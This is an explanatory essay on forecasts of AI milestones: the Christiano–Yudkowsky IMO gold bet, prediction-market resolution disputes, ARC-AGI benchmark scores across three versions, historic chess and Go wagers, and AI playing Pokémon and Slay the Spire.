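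*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes an account of a 16 July meeting where organisers and participating companies agreed to delay announcements until at least 28 July so that the students could enjoy their success. OpenAI was not at the meeting. Brown said that an IMO board member had asked the company only to wait until after the closing ceremony, which it did. Google got permission to announce early.

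### Was the fall in price reasonable?

A fall from 50% to 26% changes the odds of gold from 1:1 to about 0.35:1. Only evidence nearly three times as likely to appear that week if no laboratory had reached gold as if one had would justify that change.

The lack of an announcement was weak evidence that the models had failed. Google had announced its 2024 result about a week after the students sat the exam, so a few days of silence in 2025 were to be expected whether or not a model had succeeded. Traders knew about the 2024 timing, though they may not have known about the agreement to wait.

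The scores of the public models were better evidence, because 13 points is a long way from 35. But other public information pointed the opposite way. Google had come within a point of gold a year earlier, although with more time. In May it announced that Deep Think, then unreleased, had solved a fairly hard problem from the US contest. On the other hand, traders could reasonably doubt whether any company would enter under the official time limits. Some fall was justified, but 26% looks too low even without hindsight.

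The traders also seem to have overestimated how much progress was needed to get from 13 points to 35. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, to argue that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve.

| Problem | Subject | Difficulty, from 5 to 50 | OpenAI's and Google's models |
|---|---|---|---|
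| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Not solved |

The contest usually has two hard problems. In 2025 it had one, though just two other problems since 2000 had been as hard. The other five were all rated 25 or lower for difficulty, which had happened at only one other contest in that time. Christiano had foreseen that a lucky set of problems might decide the bet, and such a set came in 2025, the last year that counted.

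Public models were already close on some of these problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3 in at least one of four attempts and got substantial partial credit on problems 4 and 5. MathArena thought fixing fairly minor logical errors could raise scores a lot. For each attempt, the model produced 32 candidate solutions and compared them in pairs until one was left. This extra computing helped considerably.

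The new models therefore improved mainly in reliability. With one submission per problem, they produced five proofs without a logical gap. The first problem was the easiest for people, yet no public model solved it on MathArena. It concerns lines that cover a triangular grid of points. A person can see that removing a line along one side leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, which reduces the problem to a small case. The experimental models reached the same conclusion through paragraphs of algebra. As Epoch AI suggests, they may simply have needed more time to work around their poor spatial intuition.

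That account fits the scores, but it can make the result look easier to forecast than it was. A trader who knew that five of the problems were within reach still had to guess whether an unseen model would get all five completely right, since it would have missed gold with one serious mistake.

### How much credit does Yudkowsky get?

A likelihood ratio compares the probabilities two forecasters gave to the actual outcome. Here it is 0.16/0.08 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. Christiano described this in advance as one "bit" of credit, since a bit is a factor of two.

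If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, which is roughly an eighth of a bit. Both men expected that outcome, but Christiano stood to gain less from it than he lost when an AI won gold.

Even an update by a factor of two may be too large. One commenter would have shifted by only about 5% towards Yudkowsky, because neither man had spent much time on the question. Christiano agreed that a small update was reasonable. He had also said that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in and had little to do with their deeper disagreements about how AI would develop. By the time the bet was settled, one reader said they had lost track of what those disagreements were.

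Christiano said beforehand that an AI winning gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. It might also raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%.

Yudkowsky did better than Christiano without doing well. He still thought failure was more than five times as likely as success.

| Forecast of gold by 2025 | Date | Probability | Brier score |
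|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | 16% | 0.71 |
| Christiano | November 2021 | 8% | 0.85 |
| Domain experts | 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Manifold, market on the bet | About February 2025 | 82% | 0.03 |
| Manifold, 2025 contest | After early April 2025 | 52% | 0.23 |
| Manifold, by one commenter's account | Just before 19 July 2025 | 26% | 0.55 |

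The first four forecasts were all surprises in the sense used here, though they concern a single event and should not count as four independent errors. The superforecasters did worst. Yudkowsky gave gold seven times the probability they did, and Christiano three and a half times, although their tournament began later and left less time for AI to succeed. The July price falls just short of being a surprise, but it was much less accurate than the price five months earlier. Traders had learned a lot about public models in those five months, and were misled by it.

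Christiano won on the hardest problem, which in 2025 was problem 6, because neither laboratory solved it. He came closer to losing in 2024, when AlphaProof solved problem 6. But that was an algebra problem and problem 3 was combinatorics, so his rule made problem 3 the test, and AlphaProof failed to solve it. The time limit would have disqualified AlphaProof anyway. His 4% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0016.

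### One contest, several answers

In 2025 a trader pointed out that real-money markets gave AI about a 30% chance of winning gold, while Manifold gave it 70%. Another trader guessed that the real-money markets required the AI to be open-source. If so, both prices could be reasonable, because they were for different events.

| Market | What had to happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, any Olympiad by the end of 2025 | An AI built before the contest wins gold within the time limits, and Christiano or Yudkowsky accepts it | Yes |
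| Manifold, 2025 contest | An AI wins gold within the time limits and without the internet, and reliable publications report it within a month | Google's result met the conditions |
| Manifold, publicly accessible AI | People outside the laboratory can run the winning AI | No |
| Polymarket, 2025 | The IMO Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize shows that an AI has won | Almost certainly no |

The time limits mattered because, as the mathematician Terence Tao argued, small changes in format can turn a contestant who might miss bronze into a reliable gold medallist. His examples included giving students several days, letting a team share its progress, and having the team leader submit only the best of six solutions. He declined to comment on self-reported results whose methods the companies had not disclosed before the contest.

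This objection applies more to OpenAI than to Google. IMO coordinators graded Google's proofs, and the IMO's president confirmed the score. OpenAI arranged its own grading by three former medallists, who all had to agree. It said its model used no tools or internet and kept to the same two sessions as the students. Google gave its model general hints and a collection of good solutions to earlier problems, which students also study. Tao's examples show why models are hard to compare with one another, but most students would score zero even with several of the advantages he listed.

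Public evidence was a good enough guide for the market on publicly accessible models, though it had misled traders about secret ones. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved to "No" on 29 July, with MathArena's results as the main evidence. A trader objected that researchers had just reported solving five problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using prompts and extra steps but no new training. The market's creator replied that the researchers had given the model hints and tried one solution 20 times. Anyone who already knows the solutions can also steer a model towards them unintentionally. The creator offered to refund "Yes" bettors twice their lost winnings if the same method achieved gold or near-gold with those models on the 2026 problems.

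### The Polymarket contract that missed the gold

Polymarket's 2025 contract attracted about $1 million in trades. According to its first sentence, it would resolve to "Yes" if any AI won a gold medal at the IMO by the end of the year. But the rules required one of two sources, the Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize (a fund that rewards publicly shared models), to show that an AI had won its challenge or prize.

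The Grand Challenge required developers to make the AI open source before the first day of the contest. In 2021, Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make a forecast wrong even if the technology existed, so he made his own forecast about whether the capability would exist. OpenAI's and Google's winning models were both private, so neither could satisfy the rule.

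In the contract's last trades, around the end of 2025, "No" sold for 99.9 cents, according to Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket, so traders were treating "No" as settled. Other Polymarket contracts from the same months support this reading. In September 2025, two months after the announcements, Polymarket's *Nothing Ever Happens AI Edition* still listed an AI winning IMO gold among the events that might happen by the end of the year. In November, Polymarket opened a contract for 2026 with the same two sources.

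A "No" here is correct under the rules but would be badly misleading in a record of forecasts about AI's abilities. People who bought "No" shares got paid whether they had doubted the technology or merely read the rules. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year* was similar because it relied on verification by the Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets, the trading firm behind the AIMO Prize.

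The price of the 2026 contract moved even more strangely. "Yes" cost 82 cents in June 2026, before the contest, according to Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*. By August, after AI systems had got perfect scores, it cost between 15 and 22 cents on Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*. Most likely, traders had been betting on whether AI could win gold, then noticed that neither named source had declared a winner. Only about $10,000 had been traded, so a few people could also move the price a long way.

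### Perfect scores in 2026

For 2026, the more interesting question was whether an AI could solve all six problems. Manifold's market *Perfect score achieved by an AI model in the International Math Olympiad* put the chance at 62% in February 2026, and one trader remarked that the price had stayed at 60–70% for a year.

In July, at the contest in Shanghai, Huawei's Celia and dots-note-3.0, from the social media company Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote), each scored full marks of 42 points. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that the companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam, worked within a set time, and sent their solutions to the organisers for grading. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks. The RedNote system was the lightest of three models in its family, according to Chen (2026)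 in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*.

The 62% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.14. The success was no surprise, as traders had apparently learned to expect rapid progress. Christiano had given AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem at any of the four contests up to 2025. AI solved the hardest problem at the next contest.

Only a few private systems had succeeded in 2025, but this time others did too. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to four other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that each scored 42 points. In *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, the coding company Cline reported its own test of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model whose weights anyone can download. It scored 30 points, one above the gold cutoff, for 12 cents. Claude Fable 5 cost about 140 times as much to run.

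## The ARC grid puzzles

The puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. The AI researcher François Chollet published them in 2019, and their makers later renamed the collection ARC-AGI, after "artificial general intelligence".

### How a task works

Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and draw the result. Grids can have up to 30 × 30 cells and ten colours, and the solver gets two attempts per test grid (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC Prize 2024*).

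Here is a small invented task, in which R is red, B is blue and a dot is an empty cell.

```
          Pair 1    Pair 2    Pair 3    Test
Input     R . .     . . .     . R .     . B .
          . . .     . B .     . . .     . . .
          . . .     . . .     . . B     . . R

Output    R R R     . B .     R R B     ?
          . . .     . B .     . . B
          . . .     . B .     . . B
```

The first pair suggests that a red cell fills its row, and the second that a blue cell fills its column. A row and a column always cross, and the third pair shows that blue wins where they do. In the test grid, blue therefore fills the middle column, red fills the bottom row, and the cell where they meet is blue:

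```
. B .
. B .
R B R
```

Without the third pair, a solver could use one attempt for each colour at the crossing.

The claim that the puzzles are easy for people needs some qualification. The first two people to try the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, but they were probably not typical. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation tasks.

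### Why practice was not supposed to help

Chollet designed ARC to remove the advantage that a model gets, in algebra for example, from training on thousands of similar problems. Every task follows a different rule, and solving it takes only knowledge that small children have, such as what an object is and how to count. He argued that a neural network handles a new situation by relating it to situations in its training data, so a network that can't adapt after training has no basis for solving a task with a truly new rule.

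For years the scores supported him. GPT-3 got 0% on the public evaluation tasks. The best entry in a 2020 contest, which used brute-force search through combinations of simple operations, got 20% on the private tasks. By early 2024 the record had risen only to 33%.

The argument left two approaches open, however. A new rule can be made of familiar parts, so a program that tries enough combinations of them may find it. A model can also keep adapting after its main training ends. In test-time training, developers briefly retrain the model on each task's example pairs, usually with many altered copies, before it answers.

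### What forecasters expected in 2024

In June 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize, a contest that offered $600,000 to the first team to score 85% on 100 private tasks. Entries had to run offline on one graphics processor in under 12 hours, a run that cost about $10. A separate leaderboard allowed commercial models and up to $10,000 of computing. It used 100 "semi-private" tasks, which the organisers had not published but had sent to the companies' servers.

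The forecasts covered different events:

- **85% on ARC, with no deadline.** On Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%*, the median forecast was July 2026, and the forecasters gave only a 25% chance to a date before late June 2025. There were just four of them.
- **85% on the private tasks by the end of 2025.** Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* stood at 49% in mid-December 2024.
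- **50% by GPT-4 or Claude Opus in 2024.** Manifold's *Will GPT4/Opus report >50% score on ARC in 2024?* stood at 28% at some point in the second half of the year.

Nobody won the $600,000 that year. The table gives the main scores from 2024, including those of OpenAI's o3, which came after the contest.

| System | Method | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindsAI | Test-time training | Private | 55.5% |
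| The ARChitects (contest winners) | Test-time training | Private | 53.5% |
| Ryan Greenblatt, with GPT-4o | Search over programs | Semi-private | 43% |
| o1-preview | Direct prompt | Semi-private | 18% |
| GPT-4o | Direct prompt | Semi-private | 5% |
| o3, within the $10,000 limit | Reasoning model | Semi-private | 75.7% |
| o3, with 172 times the computing | Reasoning model | Semi-private | 87.5% |

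MindsAI had the highest score in the contest but did not win, because it chose not to publish its code.

### Did GPT-4o solve the puzzles, or did the script?

The third market turned on the work of Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Soon after the contest opened, he reported 50% on the public tasks with GPT-4o, which scored only 9% on them when asked directly. His method had four steps:

1. Show GPT-4o the example pairs and ask for a Python program that turns each input into its output.
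2. Do this thousands of times for every task.
3. Run the programs on the examples, pick the most promising failures, show GPT-4o where their output went wrong, and ask for corrections.
4. Choose among the programs that reproduce the examples, and run them on the test grid.

In the invented task above, GPT-4o might write a program that paints the blue columns first and the red rows second. That program gets the first two pairs right, but it leaves a red cell in the top right corner of the third. The check rejects the program, and reversing the order fixes the error.

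The method works because the model needs to be right only occasionally. Greenblatt generated about 8,000 programs per task. If one program in a thousand is correct, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the 8,000 is correct is 99.97%. Testing the programs on the example pairs then rules out most of the incorrect ones.

The market's rules required a public demonstration of GPT-4 or Opus "solving at least 50% of the ARC questions" and did not mention outside software. One trader would have accepted a script that turned the grids into text, gave long instructions or explained the model's mistakes to it, but thought Greenblatt's script did too much, since it sorted tasks by grid size, sent thousands of prompts and chose the best 12 attempts to revise. In this trader's view, a human strategy written into code had solved the puzzles with GPT-4o's help. Another trader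 replied that neither the script nor the model could have solved them alone. Others wanted to cancel the market because people had bet on different readings of the question.

The market's creator had already said that the method would count, and then tied the result to the public leaderboard, which accepted such hybrids. This made the dispute largely irrelevant, because Greenblatt's verified score on the public tasks was 42%, below the threshold. "Yes" was right only for someone who accepted both the script and Greenblatt's own figure. The title's threshold was "more than" 50% and the rules' was "at least" 50%, so a score of exactly 50% would have caused another argument. If the answer was "No", the 28% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.08.

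Greenblatt's score is a fair measure of what GPT-4o and a search can do together, just as the scores in Taelin's contest measured a model and a prompt together. It is weaker evidence about GPT-4o alone, because a brute-force search with no language model scored 40% in the same year's contest, and Chollet and colleagues calculate that all the entries from 2020 combined would have scored 49%. But Chollet, who designed the puzzles, had himself proposed in 2020 that a neural network should guide a search over programs, so he had foreseen this kind of method.

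### o3, fifteen days later

The contest's technical report described ARC-AGI as unbeaten on 5 December 2024. It attributed the slow improvement since 2020 to a lack of progress towards general intelligence. It estimated that Greenblatt's method could reach 85% by generating about 100 million programs per task, which would cost millions of dollars for 100 tasks.

On 20 December, Chollet announced that o3 had passed 85%, though only with far more computing than the leaderboard allowed. In the announcement, which Willison (2024) reproduces, he noted that GPT models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%. He called o3's jump surprising and wrote that "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated".

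OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training tasks. This broke no rule, because those tasks exist to teach the format, but it means o3 was not new to this kind of puzzle when it was tested.

The same result settled the forecasts in different ways. Metaculus closed its question on the day of the announcement, more than 18 months before the median forecast. Forecasters had given a date that early less than a 25% chance, so it counts as a surprise in the sense used here. Greenblatt's own market on Manifold, *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, had a cost limit. One trader pointed out that o3 had gone well over it, and another regretted buying before reading the fine print. The efficient version of o3 had scored 83%, just short of the 85% target.

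The market on the private tasks almost certainly ended in "No", because nobody claimed the prize in 2024 or 2025. A market on the same event had fallen to 9% at one point in 2025, according to Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025*. As with Polymarket's Olympiad contract, AI reached the score in the market's title, but people who bet on "No" still won. The organisers had meanwhile moved the contest to harder puzzles, so there was little reason to submit entries for the old ones.

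### The second version

ARC-AGI-2 came out on 24 March 2025. It kept the coloured grids but used rules with several steps, rules that apply in sequence, and symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people took about 300 seconds on an average task, up from 30. The makers tested the tasks on more than 400 people and kept only the tasks that at least two people had solved within two attempts. The "100%" they quote for humans therefore means that some people could solve each task, not that a typical person would solve them all.

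Leading reasoning models at first scored below 10%. ARC Prize reported in December 2025 that the best entry in that year's contest scored 24%, at a cost of 20 cents per task.

Forecasters did well on this contest. The crowd on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, gave a 54% chance to a winning score between 20% and 30%. Manifold's market *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?* had stood at 16% before it resolved to "No" on 5 December.

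But those doubters were right only about a contest with a tight budget. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% on ARC-AGI-2 that same December, according to a list of scores by IntuitionLabs, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026. By 9 June, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed Claude Fable 5 at 89.2%.

Contest entrants caught up within the year. On 4 December 2026 the organisers announced that four teams had passed 85% on the private tasks (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. Program search was still useful. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with an open-source model and four modest graphics processors. Its agents write and test programs for each task, and another process inspects and revises their answers. The basic idea is Greenblatt's, though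 the model now writes the tests and manages its own files.

Traders had been slow to expect this. The table lists the market forecasts for the first two versions, with verdicts based on the written rules.

| Event | Date of forecast | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 or Opus gets 50% in 2024 | Late 2024 | 28% | Probably no | 0.08 |
| 85% on version 1's private tasks by end of 2025 | December 2024 | 49% | Almost certainly no | 0.24 |
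| Winning score of 50% on version 2 in 2025 | 2025 | 16% | No | 0.03 |
| Grand Prize before 2026 | November 2025 | 9% | No | 0.01 |
| Grand Prize in 2025 or 2026 | November 2025 | 25% | Yes | 0.56 |
| Grand Prize before 2027 | 2025 | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Grand Prize before 2027 | June 2026 | 45% | Yes | 0.30 |

The 25% forecast, from Manifold's *In what year will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed?*, is just low enough to count as a surprise. The market's 33 traders thought 2027–2029 was the most likely period. The June price is harder to justify, because commercial models had already passed 85% and traders only had to judge whether open-source models could do the same within the contest's cost limit. The title of Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* was also potentially misleading. The market's rules described the prize as a reward for reaching 85%, but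 ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page said it would go to the top score in 2026, whatever that was. Chen's score of 91.25% met both conditions.

### The third version

ARC-AGI-3, which launched on 25 March 2026 according to ARC Prize's *Blog*, replaced the single puzzle with a short game. A model sees a 64 × 64 grid, has a handful of possible actions, and gets no instructions, not even about what counts as winning. It has to discover the rules by acting, so the test is more like learning an unfamiliar video game than solving one of the older puzzles.

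The score depends on how many actions the model needs. For each level,

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

where the human figure comes from people who were playing for the first time, and a small bonus for beating them is capped. A model that takes 100 actions where people take 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes one-fifteenth of the score and the last a third. Testers stop a model that uses five times as many actions as people do.

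The first scores were 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.2% for GPT-5.4 and 0.1% for Grok 4.20. A model that finished only the introductory level of every game, using all the actions allowed, would score about 0.3%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 replays. In one common failure, a model correctly identified what a single action did but misunderstood how the game worked.

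GPT-5.6 Sol set a new record of 7.8% on 9 July. That month, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* raised the question of whether such low scores were a "fleeting artifact" that better memory would remove. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on 2 September.

The last figure depends on the scaffold, the software used to run the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores on the semi-private games with two scaffolds. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, and with it Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000. With one that also preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed old material, Astra scored 99.9% for about $19,000. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard scaffold and 100% with the other kind, and Claude Fable 5.2 had the best standard score, 81.2%. Tufa Labs won the offline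 contest with 72.56%, too low for the $700,000 grand prize for this version, which is still unclaimed.

The best-documented forecast about ARC-AGI-3 came from its makers, who gave no probability. Before the launch, they expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games it could finish. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The makers now think that a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands a game.

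### A missing ability, or a short delay?

| Version | Released | First AI scores | First known verified score above 85% | Time taken | Best score, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | o3, December 2024 | About five years | 98.5% |
| 2 | March 2025 | Single digits | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Under 15 months | 95.8% |
| 3 | March 2026 | 0.1–0.5% | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Just over five months | 100% |

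Chollet and his colleagues regard each version as a measure of the "residual gap" between AI and people. They have a good case that the gaps were real. Models with no reasoning step still did poorly on the first version in March 2026, so Chollet was largely right about the kind of system he had in mind in 2019. His claims about those systems did not hold for reasoning models.

The makers also suspect that high scores on the first two versions exaggerate the ability to handle something new. A company can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the solutions. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC. Practice may have helped after all, once there was enough to cover most kinds of rule that people think up.

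This explanation fits the third version less well. Its private games are deliberately unlike the 25 public ones, yet AI mastered them faster than it did the earlier versions' puzzles. Companies could have trained on invented games too, but the games' makers describe Astra as "meaningful progress towards generalization".

Some of the original gap may also have come from the test. OpenAI had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by changing how the software handled the model's memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues got about 99% on the public games in July, when the best verified score on the semi-private ones was 7.8%. Such results can overstate a model's ability, because the people who design the software around it, called a scaffold, may know the games. In the foundation's trials, one scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0%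 to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

The two readings are compatible, since a gap can be real and brief. How long the gap lasts matters more to a forecaster, and the reasons people gave for the failures were a poor guide to that. Someone who predicted at each launch that no AI would reach 85% within two years would have been right about the first version and wrong about the second. For the third, the prediction has already failed with the scaffold that preserves reasoning, but could still prove right with the standard one. Three cases are too few to project the next delay, and the first includes years when language models were far weaker and the prizes much smaller.

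A low first score is also less informative than it looks, because the makers design each version around what current models do badly. They plan to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. Its first scores will probably be low for the same reason.

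## Chess, Go, Pokémon and Slay the Spire

Unlike ARC's puzzles, chess, Go and Pokémon were not designed around the weaknesses of AI, and people have bet on AI failing at such games for much longer. In two older wagers, one on chess and one on Go, the doubter won the bet but later lost to a computer at the same game.

### Levy's chess bet, 1968

In August 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat the AI pioneer John McCarthy in a friendly game at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy replied that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong (Levy and Newborn, 1982, *The Levy Bet*). McCarthy took half the bet, and their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took the other half.

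Levy earned £895 a year at the time. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), he recalls that he had easily beaten a chess program a few weeks earlier and felt "absolutely certain" of winning. Two more researchers, one of them Seymour Papert, later joined for £250 each, and Michie raised his share, bringing the total to £1,250. Papert wanted to give the programs only five years, but Levy refused because he thought that would be unfair to Papert. Nobody seems to have asked for odds, so the bet implies only that Levy thought the programs were at least as likely to fail as to succeed.

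Levy played the deciding match in Toronto in 1978 against a program called Chess 4.7. The program could search only a few moves ahead, so Levy guarded against short tactical tricks and otherwise made quiet moves whose purpose would emerge much later. He nearly lost the first game but drew it, and had 2½ points after three games. In the fourth, he tried sharp, tactical play to see what would happen, and lost. He went back to quiet play in the fifth game and won the match 3½–1½.

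McCarthy sent a cheque and wrote that he did not mind losing. He had expected an intelligent program to beat Levy, and was sorry that progress had come instead from brute-force programs that examined huge numbers of positions.

Levy then bet $1,000 that no program would beat him for another five years, and won again in 1984 by beating Cray Blitz, the world computer champion. He made no more bets, because he could see how fast programs were improving. Instead he and *Omni* magazine offered $5,000 to the first team whose program beat him. Deep Thought won the prize by beating him 4–0 on 12 and 13 December 1989.

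Levy had predicted that exact score. The program's operator, quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Levy versus Deep Thought 1989*, wrote that betting odds before the match strongly favoured Levy. The bettors may have trusted his record, since he had not lost a match in 21 years. But Levy knew that he had not played seriously against people for over a decade, and that Deep Thought was much stronger than he had ever been.

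McCarthy's forecast came true about 11 years late. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts in 1984 could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human player. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

### Tromp's Go bet, 1997

Amateur Go players rise through the kyu grades to 1-kyu, and the next rank up is 1-dan. In 1997 Darren Cook, a software developer, asked Go programmers and others when a program would first reach 1-dan. John Tromp, a 1-kyu player, thought the answers were too optimistic. According to the match page on computer-go.info, Tromp offered to bet $1,000 that no program would beat him over ten games by the end of 2010, and Cook accepted.

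Go programs of the time were easy to exploit. According to the results table on computer-go.info, a 5-kyu amateur gave HandTalk a 20-stone head start in 1998 and still beat it, after studying its weaknesses over many games. Faster computers did little to help such programs. In 2006, nine years into the bet, researchers published a method that judges moves by playing out many partly random games from each, with more games for the promising moves. Programs that used this method improved with more computing power.

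By 2010 the original terms needed revising. Cook and Tromp shortened the match to seven games and agreed to allow a cluster of computers worth up to $5,000, although the 1997 terms allowed any hardware Cook could bring. They also let the program use a remote computer after the second game. Tromp beat Many Faces of Go in the first four games, on 28 and 29 December, and so won the bet two days before the deadline.

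Tromp had improved to 2-dan since 1997, so a program could have reached 1-dan on time, as the optimists in Cook's survey expected, and still lost the match.

The strongest program, Zen, was also missing because its author did not enter it. Zen had reached 3-dan on an online Go server in 2009, which suggested that it should beat Tromp. It might still have lost, because a person who practises against a program can learn its weaknesses. The result therefore shows only that Many Faces of Go could not beat Tromp in 2010.

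According to the British Go Association's *London Open 2010*, Tromp said afterwards that he would not repeat the bet because he expected to lose within a couple of years. But he agreed to a rerun against Zen in January 2012 and lost 3–1. American Go E-Journal's *John Tromp Faces a New Challenger in Shodan Go Bet Rerun* (2012) put Zen at 4 to 5 dan by then, so it had improved since the original match. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1.

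Levy and Tromp were both right about their deadlines, but their wins gave little indication of how long people would stay ahead. Levy stayed ahead for 11 years after his first deadline and Tromp for just over one. Both men noticed that programs were improving and stopped betting, but someone who knew only that the doubter had won could easily have missed the trend.

### Claude plays Pokémon

Each of these programs was built for one game, so their success did not show whether a language model could play. In April 2023 a prediction market gave a 34% chance that language models would get much better at chess within five years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023). Scott Alexander's own estimate was lower.

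Pokémon became the best-known test. It needs no quick reactions, but a player has to explore a large world, remember where things are and pursue goals for many hours. The project Claude Plays Pokémon began streaming its attempts in February 2025. Its scaffold works in a loop:

1. Software sends Claude a picture of the screen, with some facts from the game's memory, such as the player's location.
2. Claude writes out its reasoning and chooses buttons to press, or picks a spot on the screen to walk to.
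3. The software carries out the action and sends the new screen.
4. Claude saves useful discoveries in a file of notes. When the conversation gets too long, a summary replaces it.

Early models got stuck mainly because they misread the small, blocky pictures and remembered poorly. A model might mistake a wall for a path, try to walk through it, and write in its notes that the route was open. After the next summary, it still had the note but not the original evidence, so it could keep returning to the same wall for hours.

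A scaffold that gives the model more help can get around these weaknesses. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025 using a scaffold that mapped the areas it had explored and let it call on helpers to plan routes. A forecast about Pokémon therefore has to specify how much help the model may have.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher and forecaster, did so in January 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She gave about an 80% chance that by the end of the year AI would play Pokémon or a similarly difficult game at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. Developers could not train the model specially for the task, and the scaffold could give no more help than Claude Plays Pokémon did. (She also gave 80% to AI solving the hardest problem at that year's Olympiad, which it did in July.)

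In August, Cotra scored her forecasts in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models, and counted her Pokémon forecast as achieved. Claude Opus 4.7 had finished Pokémon Red in May, after about 112,000 steps over several months. Claude Fable finished FireRed, a remake of the same game, in June after about 50 hours.

The May result alone would not have been enough, since few ten-year-olds need months of play. Fable's 50 hours is much closer to the time a child would take. Cotra also compares computing use. She roughly estimates that a child's brain does about 10^15 operations per second and a leading model about 4 × 10^11 per token. A model would have to process 2,500 tokens per second to use as much computing as the child, so she considers Claude the more efficient learner.

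That comparison doesn't account for each player's prior knowledge. Pokémon Red came out in 1996, and the many online guides to it were probably in the models' training data. The forecast did not exclude such knowledge, so it came true and gets a Brier score of 0.04. But Cotra cares about games mainly as a test of whether a model can learn something new by playing, and an old, famous game is a poor test of that.

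### Slay the Spire 2

Cotra chose a newer game, Slay the Spire 2, for her harder forecast. It is a single-player card game that went on sale unfinished in March 2026. The player starts with a small, weak deck and fights through three acts, adding cards and choosing a route along the way.

*AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and Komiyama, 2026) explains why the game is difficult. A run with one of the characters takes about 800 decisions, and the cards and enemies that appear are random, so a player can lose after playing well. Cards that help in the first fights may also leave the deck unable to beat the final bosses, which require damage that keeps growing during a fight. The difficulty levels range from Ascension 0, the easiest, to Ascension 10.

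In January, before the game came out, Cotra gave a 20% chance that AI would match a top player's win rate by the end of 2026. Under her conditions, the model could not have trained on guides to the game or been specially trained to play it, and it had to use a generic scaffold, but it could take some time to learn, as a person would. In August she described the human rival as a top player with 50 hours of practice. That probably makes the target easier to reach, since even a very good player should keep improving after 50 hours.

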